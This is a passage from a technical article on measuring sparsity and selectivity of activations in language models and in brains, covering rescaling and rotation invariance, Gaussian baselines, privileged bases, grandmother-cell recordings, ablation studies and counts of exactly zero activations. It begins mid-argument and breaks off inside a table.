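Only L0 is generally unchanged when neurons are rescaled separately, because zero stays zero at any scale. We could move the effective number anywhere between 1 and 4 by giving each of the four active neurons its own scaling factor.

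Rescaling a neuron can change which input looks sparser, even within one network. Suppose input A activates two neurons at 4 and 1, and input B activates them at 2 and 2. A looks sparser, with an effective number of 1.25 compared with 2 for B. Dividing the first neuron's activations by 4 changes A to (1, 1) and B to (0.5, 2), which swaps their effective numbers.

*Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026) lists the pairs of weight matrices in a transformer that allow this exchange. Kim uses one factor for a whole matrix, but ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so each neuron can have its own factor. The exchange is not exact for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, though it comes close for neurons with large positive inputs. Dividing an input of 10 by 4 gives a GELU output of 2.48, where exact scaling would give 2.50. Dividing an input of 1 by 4 gives 0.15 instead of 0.21.

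Most current language models use gated feed-forward layers. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the vectors inside such a layer. The up-projection is a linear function of the layer's input, the gate is a nonlinearity applied to another linear function of that input, and the intermediate vector is their coordinate-by-coordinate product. Because the up-projection is linear, we can multiply any of its coordinates by a nonzero constant and divide the corresponding outgoing weights by the same constant without changing the layer's output. This rescaling changes the up-projection and the intermediate vector but not the gate.

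Rescaling also affects rules that delete small activations. Szatkowski and colleagues keep the fewest coordinates whose magnitudes add up to a chosen share of $L_1$. At a share of 40 per cent, their rule keeps only the first neuron of the example. After we divide that neuron's activation by 4, the rule keeps the two neurons at 2 and deletes the first, even though the first neuron's effect on the next layer has not changed.

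The scales in a trained network are not entirely arbitrary, because they result from the initial weights and the optimiser, but they tell us little about how much a neuron contributes on a given input. Kim gives some support for the view that training settles the scales. Multiplying a matrix by $c$ divides its gradient by $c$, and standard optimisers do not compensate, so two equivalent networks diverge during training. Kim rescaled matrix pairs in a saved model of 123.8 million parameters and resumed training. The loss barely changed at the restart, but the final perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 3.78 higher than in the control.

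### Ways to fix the scale

The most direct remedy is to multiply each activation by the length of the neuron's outgoing weight vector, giving $a_i \lVert w_i \rVert$. This product is the size of the neuron's contribution to the next vector, and rescaling does not change it. Using it assumes that only size matters. But two neurons whose contributions point in opposite directions can cancel each other and still count as two, and some directions may have no effect on later layers.

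Another remedy divides each coordinate by its root mean square over a dataset. This treats all neurons as equally important on average, which greatly inflates rare ones. If a layer has 1,000 neurons that are always active at 1, and another that is active at 1 on only one token in 10,000, the effective number on that token is 1,001. The rare neuron's root mean square is 0.01, so standardising raises its activation to 100 and cuts the effective number to 2.5. The result also depends on the dataset, and a neuron that never fires has no standardised value. Subtracting the mean too would turn exact zeros into non-zero values and make L0 useless.

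A method for compressing models connects the two remedies. SmoothQuant, which *Faster Inference of LLMs using FP8 on the Intel Gaudi* (2025) describes, divides each activation by a factor $s_i$ and multiplies the matching weights by it:

$$s_i = \frac{r_{x,i}^{\,\alpha}}{r_{w,i}^{\,1-\alpha}} .$$

Here $r_{x,i}$ is the coordinate's largest magnitude in sample data, $r_{w,i}$ is the largest magnitude among its outgoing weights, and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\alpha = 0$ this multiplies each activation by its largest outgoing weight. At $\alpha = 1$ it divides each activation by its own maximum, which is a form of standardising. Every $\alpha$ cancels an earlier rescaling, because dividing a neuron by 4 also divides its $s_i$ by 4. But the scores still depend on the choice of $\alpha$, which is a convention. If the four active values in the example were also those neurons' maxima, and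 each neuron's largest outgoing weight were 1, the effective number would be 2.72 at $\alpha = 0$, 3.57 at $\alpha = 1/2$ and 4 at $\alpha = 1$.

Kim uses another convention, which gives the two weight matrices in each pair the same norm, and proves that exactly one rescaling does this.

### Learned gains in normalisation layers

RMSNorm divides the vector by its root mean square, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. The next weight matrix could absorb these gains without changing the output, so a score computed after the gains are applied depends on where the model stores them.

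The difference can be large. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model in which most gains were close to 1, but the gain on one coordinate fell as low as 0.004. That coordinate was an outlier dimension, with large values on nearly every token. Suppose a vector has one coordinate at 50 and 999 at 1. Its effective number is 13. Applying a gain of 0.004 to the large coordinate and 1 to the others raises it to 999.

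The score before the gains describes what the residual stream holds, while the score after them is closer to describing what the next layer uses. Each layer has its own gains, so one residual vector has a separate score after the gains for each layer.

Before division by the root mean square, a coordinate can't be rescaled independently, because changing it changes the root mean square and therefore every other coordinate after the division. Qiu and colleagues used this link by training a model with a second set of gains before the division. The large values moved from the activations into the parameters, and the largest activation was 640, compared with 2,800 without the extra gains. The model's loss was also slightly lower.

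### Rotation

Rotating the axes preserves a vector's length and its angles with other vectors, but not its concentration. If the first axis points along the example vector, its coordinates become (5, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), with an effective number of 1. Another rotation makes all eight coordinates equal to 1.77 and the effective number 8. A single vector's effective number can therefore take any value from 1 to $N$, depending on the basis. The effective numbers for a whole dataset can't be chosen as freely, because all inputs share one basis, and a rotation can align its axes with at most $N$ directions, all perpendicular to one another.

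*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) rotates the residual stream of real models without changing their outputs. It first merges the gains of each RMSNorm into the next weight matrices, then rotates every matrix that writes to the residual stream and applies the inverse rotation to every matrix that reads from it. RMSNorm does not interfere, because it divides by a length that rotation preserves. The rotation is a randomised Hadamard matrix, whose entries all have magnitude $1/\sqrt{N}$, so a spike of 64 in one of 4,096 coordinates becomes 1 or −1 in each of them. In Llama-2 this removed the outliers, so weights and activations could be stored in 4 bits with little loss of accuracy. Before that compression, the rotated model gives the same outputs as the original, but its residual vectors are no longer concentrated.

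A score is therefore informative about features only if the basis is privileged, meaning that something in the architecture or training distinguishes its axes from other directions. The nonlinearity does this for feed-forward neurons, which makes features more likely to align with individual neurons, but superposition can still prevent that alignment.

### What a random vector scores

A random rotation turns any vector into a random direction. In high dimensions, the coordinates of a random direction behave like independent draws from a normal distribution, up to a common factor. Any vector would therefore score the same as a Gaussian vector in a basis unrelated to the network. We can compute these scores from a few averages. Let $x$ and $y$ be independent standard normal variables and $N$ be large.

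The mean of $x^2$ is 1 and the mean of $x^4$ is 3, so the participation ratio computed from squares is $N^2/(3N) = N/3$.

The squared shares are $x_i^2/N$, which gives $H = \ln N - \mathbb{E}[x^2 \ln x^2]$. Differentiating the known formula $\mathbb{E}\lvert x \rvert^{2s} = 2^s\,\Gamma(s+\tfrac12)/\sqrt{\pi}$ at $s = 1$ gives $\mathbb{E}[x^2 \ln x^2] = 2 - \gamma - \ln 2 \approx 0.730$, where $\gamma \approx 0.577$ is Euler's constant. So the effective number is $e^H \approx 0.48N$.

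For standard normal activations, the mean of $\lvert x \rvert$ is $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$, so $L_1/L_2 \approx 0.80\sqrt{N}$ and the Hoyer measure approaches $1 - 0.80 = 0.20$ as $N$ grows.

For independent standard normal variables $x$ and $y$, the Gini index of the magnitudes is $D/(2m)$, where $m$ is the average of $\lvert x \rvert$ and $D$ is the average absolute difference between $\lvert x \rvert$ and $\lvert y \rvert$. Let $u = (x+y)/\sqrt2$ and $v = (x-y)/\sqrt2$, which are also independent standard normal variables. The absolute difference between $\lvert x \rvert$ and $\lvert y \rvert$ is $\sqrt2$ times the smaller of $\lvert u \rvert$ and $\lvert v \rvert$, which averages $m - D/2$. Solving $D = \sqrt2\,(m - D/2)$ gives a Gini index of $\sqrt2 - 1 \approx 0.41$.

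**Top-k Energy.** Let $t$ be the threshold that a share $k$ of the magnitudes exceeds. Integration by parts gives $k + 2t\varphi(t)$ for the energy above $t$, where $\varphi$ is the normal density. This is 0.28 for $k = 0.05$ ($t = 1.96$) and 0.44 for $k = 0.10$ ($t = 1.645$).

A ReLU layer needs a different baseline. If its inputs are Gaussian with mean zero, half of its outputs are zero, which changes the baseline value of every measure.

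| Measure | Gaussian vector | Same vector after a ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Top-5% Energy | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Top-10% Energy | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Effective number, from squares | 0.48N | 0.24N |
| Participation ratio, from squares | 0.33N | 0.17N |
| Hoyer | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Gini | 0.41 | 0.71 |

Results are easy to misread without these values. A Top-5% Energy of 0.30 is six times what equal coordinates would give, but barely more than a random vector gives. A random vector of 4,096 coordinates has an effective number of about 1,975, so a score of 2,000 is not evidence that half the coordinates are idle.

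The Gaussian baseline assumes that all coordinates vary equally. If half of them have a standard deviation of 3 and the rest have 1, the participation ratio drops from $N/3$ to about $N/4.9$, even though the coordinates are still independent. A stricter baseline is to shuffle each coordinate's values across inputs, which keeps each coordinate's spread and removes only the tendency of certain coordinates to be large together.

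### Is the residual stream's basis special?

In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah used the Gaussian baseline to test whether the coordinates were arbitrary. If they were, each feature would have a random direction, and a sum of such features would have roughly Gaussian coordinates, with a kurtosis of about 3. (For coordinates with mean zero, kurtosis is $N$ divided by the participation ratio from squares.) A kurtosis of 3 doesn't show that the coordinates are arbitrary, however, because features with Gaussian activations could also produce it in a privileged basis.

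In a model with 200 million parameters, they found kurtosis far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when they randomly rotated the same activations. To find the cause, they replaced the normalisation layers with a version that treats all directions alike, but the heavy tails remained. Rotating the trained model's weights hardly changed its loss, which counted against an explanation based on rounding errors. They also trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. When all layers shared one rotation, the residual stream had a kurtosis of 3, but the same vectors had heavy tails in the basis where the layers computed. When each read and write had a different rotation, the tails nearly vanished there too. Both models performed as well as the original, so a transformer does not need a privileged basis in the residual stream.

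That left Adam as the most likely cause. Adam divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of that weight's own gradients, so its steps, unlike those of plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), depend on the axes in which the weights are stored. Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream*, trained the same 12-million-parameter model with both. The excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) passed 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD, although SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

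*From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared more optimisers on a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters. Its OrthoAdam optimiser rotates each gradient by a fixed random matrix, applies Adam and rotates the step back. The models in the first five rows of the table use a modified softmax, which lets an attention head attend to nothing, and a normalisation with a single gain.

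| Training set-up | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum, 8 times longer | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum, 8 times longer | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam, one gain per coordinate | 380.9 | 26.7 |
| OrthoAdam, ordinary softmax | 323.0 | 27.3 |

The last two rows show that Adam is not the only cause of the heavy tails. Restoring either the separate gains or the ordinary softmax brings them back, even with OrthoAdam. In the longer runs with ordinary softmax, the heavy tails were mostly at the first token, where kurtosis averaged 446, compared with 20 at the other positions.

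Larger models show the same pattern. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, trained models with 1.4 billion parameters using Muon, an optimiser that adjusts its steps along the singular directions of each weight matrix instead of weight by weight. Excess kurtosis was 1,819 with Adam and still 1,575 with Muon when Adam continued to train the embeddings. It fell to 0.04 only when they also used a single gain per normalisation layer and added a learned projection next to the embeddings. Like Park, Lee and colleagues, He and colleagues attribute the extreme values to the combination of normalisation layers and optimisers that scale each weight's update separately.

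Kurtosis figures from different papers are often not comparable. He et al. average each coordinate's squared activations over inputs before computing kurtosis, so a model without outliers scores 1 rather than 3. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) reports an excess kurtosis of 73,998 for a model trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam. A single vector's kurtosis cannot exceed its number of coordinates, so this figure presumably comes from many vectors pooled together.

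High kurtosis shows that some coordinates differ from random directions, but not that coordinates correspond to features. Kaul and colleagues suspect that the outlier coordinates are meaningless by-products of the optimiser, because the same ones stand out whatever the input. But Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence that features learned by sparse autoencoders align with these coordinates.

Since a random rotation gives every vector nearly the same score, two residual vectors differ in concentration because they line up differently with the model's axes. How much those axes differ from random ones depends on how the model was trained. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) describes Adam as the dominant optimiser for language models, but the developers of Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, trained it with a variant of Muon.

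## Recordings of single units in brains and networks

Cells in a brain are physically separate, so researchers don't have to choose which axes to measure along. They have long recorded cells one at a time and measured each one's lifetime sparseness, or selectivity. A cell that responds to almost nothing is weaker evidence of a local code than it seems, largely because recordings are incomplete. The same is true of neurons in artificial networks, where this inference is now common.

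### Selective units and sparse populations

Many studies of the visual cortex measure sparseness as $1 - A$, where $A$ is the Treves-Rolls activity. Willmore, Bulstrode and Tolhurst (2012), in *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development*, credit this version to the neuroscientists Vinje and Gallant. Willmore and colleagues applied it to 256 model neurons in two ways, across 1,000 image fragments for each neuron and across all the neurons for each fragment. They warn that for some codes the two results are "surprisingly poorly correlated". The choice of formula seems to matter less. According to Xiong, Rodríguez-Sánchez and colleagues (2015), in *Diversity priors for learning early visual features*, Willmore and Tolhurst had earlier found that kurtosis and the Treves-Rolls measure agreed closely.

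A small example shows how the two directions can differ. Each network below has four units, A to D, and receives four images as input. The lists give each unit's responses to the images in order.

| Network | A | B | C | D | Lifetime 1 − A | Population 1 − A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One busy unit | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0.59 |
| One striking image | 10, 1, 1, 1 | 10, 1, 1, 1 | 10, 1, 1, 1 | 10, 1, 1, 1 | 0.59 | 0 |
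| One unit per image | 10, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 10, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 10, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 10 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

Only the last network has anything like a local code. In the top network, one unit always dominates, as in the earlier two-unit example, so the population looks sparse although its activity carries no information about the image. Principal components analysis, which describes images by the patterns that account for most of their variation, comes close to this case because, as Willmore and colleagues note, a few of its units carry most of the variance.

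Real brains also resemble the top row surprisingly closely. Lehky, Tanaka and Sereno (2021), in *Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates*, measured the average correlation between a population's responses to different stimuli. This correlation is 1 if the same cells dominate every time and 0 if each stimulus activates an unrelated set. It ranged from 0.59 to 0.98 in 15 data sets from monkey cortex. In one monkey, the average responses of 66 cells to striped patterns and to natural images had a correlation of 0.987. In the paper's model, much of the effect comes from differences in how active the cells are when there is no stimulus. Population sparseness may therefore reflect which cells are usually active more than how the brain encodes a stimulus.

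Published descriptions of the primary visual cortex also conflict on how sparse its activity is. *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer* reports on about 1,000 cells in each of two macaques viewing 2,250 natural images. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* instead describes visual cortical neurons as distributed rather than strongly sparse, with a lifetime sparseness that varies widely between neighbouring neurons. *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons* notes that responses to natural images become sparser when the images cover more of the visual field.

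### Cells that respond to one person

The most famous selective cells come from the human medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and is important for memory. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from eight patients with epilepsy, whose doctors had implanted electrodes to locate the source of their seizures. In a first session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects. In later sessions, they saw several views of whatever had produced a response. Many of the 993 units recorded were small groups of cells that the electrodes could not separate. The 132 units that responded to at least one picture responded to 2.8 per cent of the pictures on average.

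One hippocampal unit fired about five spikes for each of seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston, and almost none for the other 80 pictures, including those of Aniston with Brad Pitt. Another responded to photographs and a drawing of Halle Berry, to pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, and to her written name. A third responded to the Sydney Opera House and also to the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for it. Of the 132 units, 51 responded consistently to different pictures of the same individual or object, but eight of those 51 did so for two individuals or objects.

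Neuroscientists call a cell that responds to only one person or thing a "grandmother cell". Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not claim to have found any, because some units responded to more than one person and the pictures covered a tiny part of what the patients could recognise. They also thought it suspicious that half an hour was enough to find a picture that activated a cell. If each cell responded to only one of 10,000 objects, a random set of 94 pictures would include that object less than 1 per cent of the time.

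### Why a short test makes a unit look dedicated

Suppose that a cell responds to a fraction $a$ of all the objects a person knows, and that an experimenter shows $S$ of them at random. Among cells of this kind that respond at all, the share that respond to exactly one picture is

$$\frac{S\,a\,(1-a)^{S-1}}{1-(1-a)^S}.$$

The table assumes that the person knows 20,000 objects.

| Fraction of objects that drive the cell | Number of objects | Responsive cells with exactly one response, 97 pictures | The same, 1,000 pictures |
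|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20 | 95% | 58% |
| 0.54% | 108 | 76% | 2% |
| 2.6% | 520 | 22% | about 0% |

With 97 pictures, about three quarters of the responsive cells in the middle row would look like grandmother cells, although each responds to 108 objects. The percentages reported for responsive cells have the opposite bias, which makes cells look less selective than they are. The average includes only cells that respond at least once, so each cell's measured fraction is at least 1/97, or about 1 per cent, even if its true fraction is a tenth of that.

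Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, included unresponsive units when estimating $a$, the fraction of cells that respond to a given picture. They assumed that $a$ is the same for all cells and used Bayes' rule to find which values fitted each of 34 sessions, with 1,425 units in total. The average estimate was 0.54 per cent, with a likely range of 0.2 to 1 per cent. Since the region has roughly a billion cells, about 5 million would respond to a typical picture. If an adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000 objects, each cell responds to about 50 to 150 of them. Waydo and colleagues regard their estimate as an upper bound. An electrode may have over 100 cells within range but usually detects one to five, and the calculation omits the silent ones. The patients also knew the people and places in the pictures, which may have produced more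 responses than unfamiliar ones would.

The assumption of a single shared value looks doubtful given their own figures. At 0.54 per cent, a typical session should have had 15.9 responsive units, with 17.9 pictures triggering a response in at least one of them. The actual averages were 7.9 units and 16.4 pictures, so the number of pictures was about as expected, but the number of responsive units was about half.

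Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, dropped the assumption that all cells respond to the same fraction of images. They analysed later recordings of 1,194 hippocampal units, with about 97 images shown per session: 1,019 units responded to none, 113 to exactly one and 62 to more than one. A single shared fraction fitted these counts very poorly, with a chi-squared error of 510 where about 4 would be normal. A model with two populations fitted well, with an error of 2.3. In this model, about 6 per cent of the cells respond to 2.6 per cent of images, and the other 94 per cent respond to about 0.1 per cent. The more responsive group would then make up nearly 40 per cent of the cells that respond during a session. The model also fitted the entorhinal cortex, which is next to the hippocampus, but not the nearby parahippocampal cortex.

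### Are these cells local codes?

In *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, Bowers restates a 2009 paper's argument that single neurons may each code for one familiar person, object or word. On this theory, a cell can also respond weakly to similar things, and recognition happens when its activity passes a threshold. Finding that a cell responds to a second thing therefore does not refute the theory.

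Plaut and McClelland (2010), in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, object that this separates what a cell responds to from what it "codes for", and recordings measure only the former. Their example is a well-known model of reading that has one unit per word. The input "blur" also partly activates the unit for "blue", so even a local code produces activity in several units. The unit for "time" is local because removing that unit removes the model's knowledge of the word. That knowledge is in the connections, so activity alone cannot establish that the unit is local. They add that showing that a cell responds to only one thing would require testing it on everything.

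They also reject Bowers's suggestion that the 50 to 150 items per cell estimated by Waydo and colleagues might all be the same person. The estimate concerns distinct objects. If each cell responded to only one object, and each object activated 0.2 per cent of cells, the cells could represent only 500 objects.

Bowers has a better answer to the complaint that there are too few cells for everything we might see. The theory needs cells only for things a person can already identify. Bowers therefore dismisses a 2017 study by Chang and Tsao, which found no cells for individual faces in monkeys, because the faces belonged to unfamiliar humans. This seems fair, but it makes the theory hard to test by recording. Even the estimate of 50 to 150 objects is not quite conclusive, because it may include some of the weak responses that Bowers allows. Two spikes could count as a response in a nearly silent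 cell, while Aniston's pictures produced about five.

Quian Quiroga and Kreiman (2010), in *Measuring sparseness in the brain*, propose reporting a sparseness measure instead of classifying codes as local or distributed, since the two lie on one continuum. This helps only if everyone uses the same measure. Rolls and Tovee (1995) concluded from their sparseness value that face cells in monkeys form a distributed code, and Waydo and colleagues compare that value, about 33 per cent, directly with their own 0.2 to 1 per cent. But Magyar and Collins show that the Treves-Rolls measure and a count of strong responses can differ greatly. For example, a cell might fire at 20 spikes per second for one stimulus in 1,000, and at rates with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for the rest. By count it responds to 0.1 per cent of stimuli, but its Treves-Rolls activity is 0.43 because the variation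 among its weak responses determines nearly all of the score.

A cell's selectivity can also change with the task. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2021), in *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations*, studied 61 concept neurons while patients compared pictures. When patients had to compare pictures with a neuron's preferred concept, 33 of the neurons also responded to other pictures, after a delay.

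Selectivity also does not show that learning has dedicated a cell to anything. In *Selectivity and Sparseness in Randomly Connected Balanced Networks*, Pehlevan and Sompolinsky (2014) simulated spiking neurons with random connections. The excitatory neurons had an average selectivity of 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1. Strong inhibition cancelled the input shared by all the neurons, so the small random differences between them determined which stimuli each one responded to.

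### Deleting selective units from artificial networks

Artificial networks remove some of these obstacles. A researcher can record every unit in a layer, test each one on millions of inputs, and delete it to see what the network loses.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) did this in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, using a small network trained on handwritten digits and convolutional networks trained on photographs. They scored each unit's class selectivity as

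$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is its mean activation for the class that activates it most and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its mean over all other classes. A unit that averages 1 for cats and 0.1 for everything else scores 0.82. They then deleted units by fixing their activations at zero. Selectivity was a poor predictor of how much a deletion hurt the network's overall performance. They also found that networks that had memorised random labels depended more on single units than networks that generalised well.

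*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) confirmed this result for overall accuracy but found that deleting one unit could badly damage accuracy on particular classes, and that class selectivity helped predict that damage. Selective units can therefore matter, although many readers had taken the earlier result to mean that they don't. Arithmetic explains much of the difference between the effects on overall accuracy and on single classes. If a network distinguishes 1,000 equally common classes and a deletion destroys its ability to recognise one of them, overall accuracy falls by at most 0.1 percentage points. Deleting a unit that contributes a little to every class can easily have a larger effect.

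Deleting a single unit can also miss a local code. Plaut and McClelland note that most local theories assume several redundant units for each item, so removing any one of them would do little harm. Later experiments trained networks to be more or less selective, which tests whether selectivity is useful in a way that deletion cannot.

### Neurons in language models

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) started from features instead of units. They trained probes, simple classifiers that predict from a layer's activations whether the text has a given feature, and limited each probe to $k$ neurons. If a probe with $k = 1$ works nearly as well as one with many neurons, a single neuron carries most of the information that such probes can extract. They tested over 100 features in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

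In early layers, many features could be read only from combinations of neurons that each responded to several unrelated things, as expected under superposition. Middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to broader features of the context, such as the language of a passage. Larger models represented features in fewer neurons on average, but with scale some features gained a dedicated neuron, some split into finer features, and others showed no clear trend.

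A single-neuron probe can score well even if the neuron is not dedicated to the feature, because the score depends on how common the feature is in the test data. Suppose a neuron fires on 95 per cent of tokens that have a feature and on 1 per cent of those that don't. If half the tokens in the test set have the feature, 99 per cent of the neuron's activations are on tokens that have it. In ordinary text where one token in 1,000 has the feature, only about 9 per cent are. The other 91 per cent may be responses to different features, as in the example of the 97 pictures.

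Entropy can also measure how selective a neuron is for particular languages. In *Language-Specific Neurons*, Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) estimated how often each neuron is active in each of several languages, turned those frequencies into shares, and selected the neurons whose shares had the lowest entropy. For example, a neuron active on 40 per cent of French tokens and 2 per cent of tokens in each of four other languages has an effective number of 1.98 languages out of five. Switching off the neurons selected for a language mainly harmed the model's performance in that language, so they matter for processing it. But in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) found that adjusting such neurons in Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo did not improve performance on tasks in languages with little training data.

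### Where is the feature stored?

Selectivity alone cannot locate a feature, even with unlimited inputs and no noise. Suppose unit A detects French text, and units B and C each copy A's activation. B passes the signal on to the output, while C has no outgoing connections. All three have identical activations on every input, so they score the same on every selectivity measure, and a probe could use any of them. Deleting A removes the signal from all three units, and deleting B removes it from the output, but deleting C does not affect the output. If A detects French by combining 50 earlier neurons, much of the information the network uses to detect French is in the connections that lead to A, and those 50 neurons need not be selective for French.

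## Counting active neurons and testing the count by deletion

Selectivity describes one unit at a time, but a whole layer's activity on one token can be described more simply by counting the active neurons, which doesn't require knowing what any neuron responds to. Papers usually report "sparsity", the share of neurons that are inactive. Counting is easy when inactive neurons have activations of exactly zero. In most current language models those activations are only close to zero, so researchers must choose how close counts as inactive, and that choice can determine the result.

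### Why some networks produce exact zeros

ReLU turns every negative input into zero. Its two common replacements are smooth. SiLU computes $x/(1+e^{-x})$, and GELU multiplies $x$ by the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. Both map large negative inputs close to zero, but they output exactly zero only when the input is zero.

| Input | ReLU | SiLU | GELU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0 | −0.03 | −0.000001 |
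| −3 | 0 | −0.14 | −0.004 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.27 | −0.16 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.84 |

In a gated layer, when a ReLU gate is zero, the intermediate activation is also zero, whatever the up-projection is. With a SiLU gate, the gate value can be close to zero while the activation is not. For example, if the gate is −0.03 and the up-projection is 30, their product is −0.9, which may be too large to ignore.

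According to *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026), GELU and SiLU largely replaced ReLU because they made training more stable and improved performance. Some newer designs again output exact zeros, as ReLU does. Squared ReLU squares the output of a ReLU, and dReLU applies a ReLU to both the gate and the up-projection. If dReLU's two ReLUs each passed half their inputs independently, a quarter of the products would be non-zero.

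The smooth functions seem to improve performance only slightly. *ReLU Strikes Back* (2023) compares versions of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, each trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens with one of the three functions. They performed similarly, but the ReLU version had far more inactive neurons. How sparse a model looks therefore depends heavily on the choice of activation function, even though that choice has little effect on what the model can do.

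### Lazy neurons

Li, You and colleagues (2022) published the first broad survey of exact zeros in transformers, *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*. They trained T5-Base, a language model with 3,072 ReLU neurons in each feed-forward layer. Before training, about half the neurons were active on a typical token, because random weights produce positive and negative inputs equally often. After training, an average of 2.7 per cent were active, or about 83 neurons per layer, and individual layers ranged from 1.1 to 12 per cent.

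A few neurons that are always on, with all the others dead, would produce the same average. In the first layer of a trained T5 model run on 409,600 tokens, about 93.5 per cent of the neurons were active on fewer than a tenth of the tokens, and a few were active on about half. Every neuron was active on at least one token, so dead neurons do not explain why so few were active on each token.

Sparse activity is not evidence that a network has learned anything about its data or that its neurons have specialised in the data's features. Li and colleagues also trained image models on random labels, and on images made of random pixels, and fewer than 10 per cent of the neurons in each layer were active. They then gave random labels to random images and never showed the same image twice, so the models had nothing to learn or even memorise. Some middle layers still had only 10 to 20 per cent of their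 neurons active, far below the initial 50 per cent.

They suggest that the cause lies in how training begins. Suppose the last layer's output is $\sum_j a_j v_j$, where $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ and $v_j$ is its outgoing weight vector, and the target is $y$. For the loss $\tfrac12\lVert \sum_j a_j v_j - y\rVert^2$, the gradient with respect to an active neuron is

$$v_i \cdot \Big(\sum_j a_j v_j - y\Big).$$

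If the outgoing weights are random, with mean zero and no correlation between neurons, every term averages to zero except $a_i\lVert v_i\rVert^2$, which is positive. Gradient descent therefore tends to reduce the activations of active neurons, since a neuron with random outgoing weights only adds noise to the output. The proof applies only at the start of training, because the weights soon depend on the targets.

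### Exact zeros in current models

In *BitSparse*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) counted exact zeros in Nemotron-H-8B, an NVIDIA model with 24 feed-forward layers of 21,504 squared-ReLU neurons each. Over 256 texts of 4,096 tokens, 92.73 per cent of activations were zero, which leaves about 1,560 active neurons per layer. The table shows the share of neurons that were active in selected layers, calculated from their figures. Its layer numbers count all the model's layers, including those that aren't feed-forward.

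| Layer | Active, average | Active neurons per token | Active, densest text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8% | 606 | 3.3% |
| 3 | 6.7% | 1,430 | 7.7% |
| 10 | 4.1% | 882 | 4.6% |
| 27 | 13.5% | 2,905 | 15.9% |
| 32 | 8.4% | 1,806 | 9.8% |
| 47 | 3.8% | 826 | 6.2% |
| 51 | 6.4% | 1,383 | 12.1% |

The active share varies almost fivefold between these layers, with no steady trend over depth. In layer 51 it nearly doubles in the densest text. Zhu and colleagues counted active neurons after squaring the activations, and warn that the square of a very small number can round to zero. This should have a negligible effect on the counts, because in the number format they used it happens only to activations of about $10^{-19}$ or less.

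They also followed a much smaller squared-ReLU model, with 162 million parameters, through training. The share of its activations at zero rose from about half to about 82 per cent, so two models with the same activation function can differ considerably in sparsity.

Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with ReLU gates and found that an average of 911 of the 5,632 neurons in a layer (16 per cent) were active. When they added a mild penalty on the sum of activations, the average fell below 30. The model trained with the penalty had a mean accuracy of 46.2 per cent on seven tasks, against 46.4 per cent for a standard model. A model can evidently perform about equally well with 30 or 900 active neurons per layer, so neither number can be the number of features the tasks require.

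Counts for individual tokens also vary widely around these averages. In the penalised model, the highest count in a layer was often more than ten times the layer's mean. The first tokens of a text activated far more neurons than later ones. Among common tokens, pieces of web addresses had some of the lowest counts, and specific words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" had some of the highest.

### How a fixed cut-off confuses sparsity with scale

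When no activation is exactly zero, the obvious way to count active neurons is to treat any activation with magnitude below a small cutoff as inactive. Suppose a vector has Gaussian coordinates and the cutoff is 0.01.

| Standard deviation of the coordinates | Share below 0.01 | Effective number, from squares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 0.48N |
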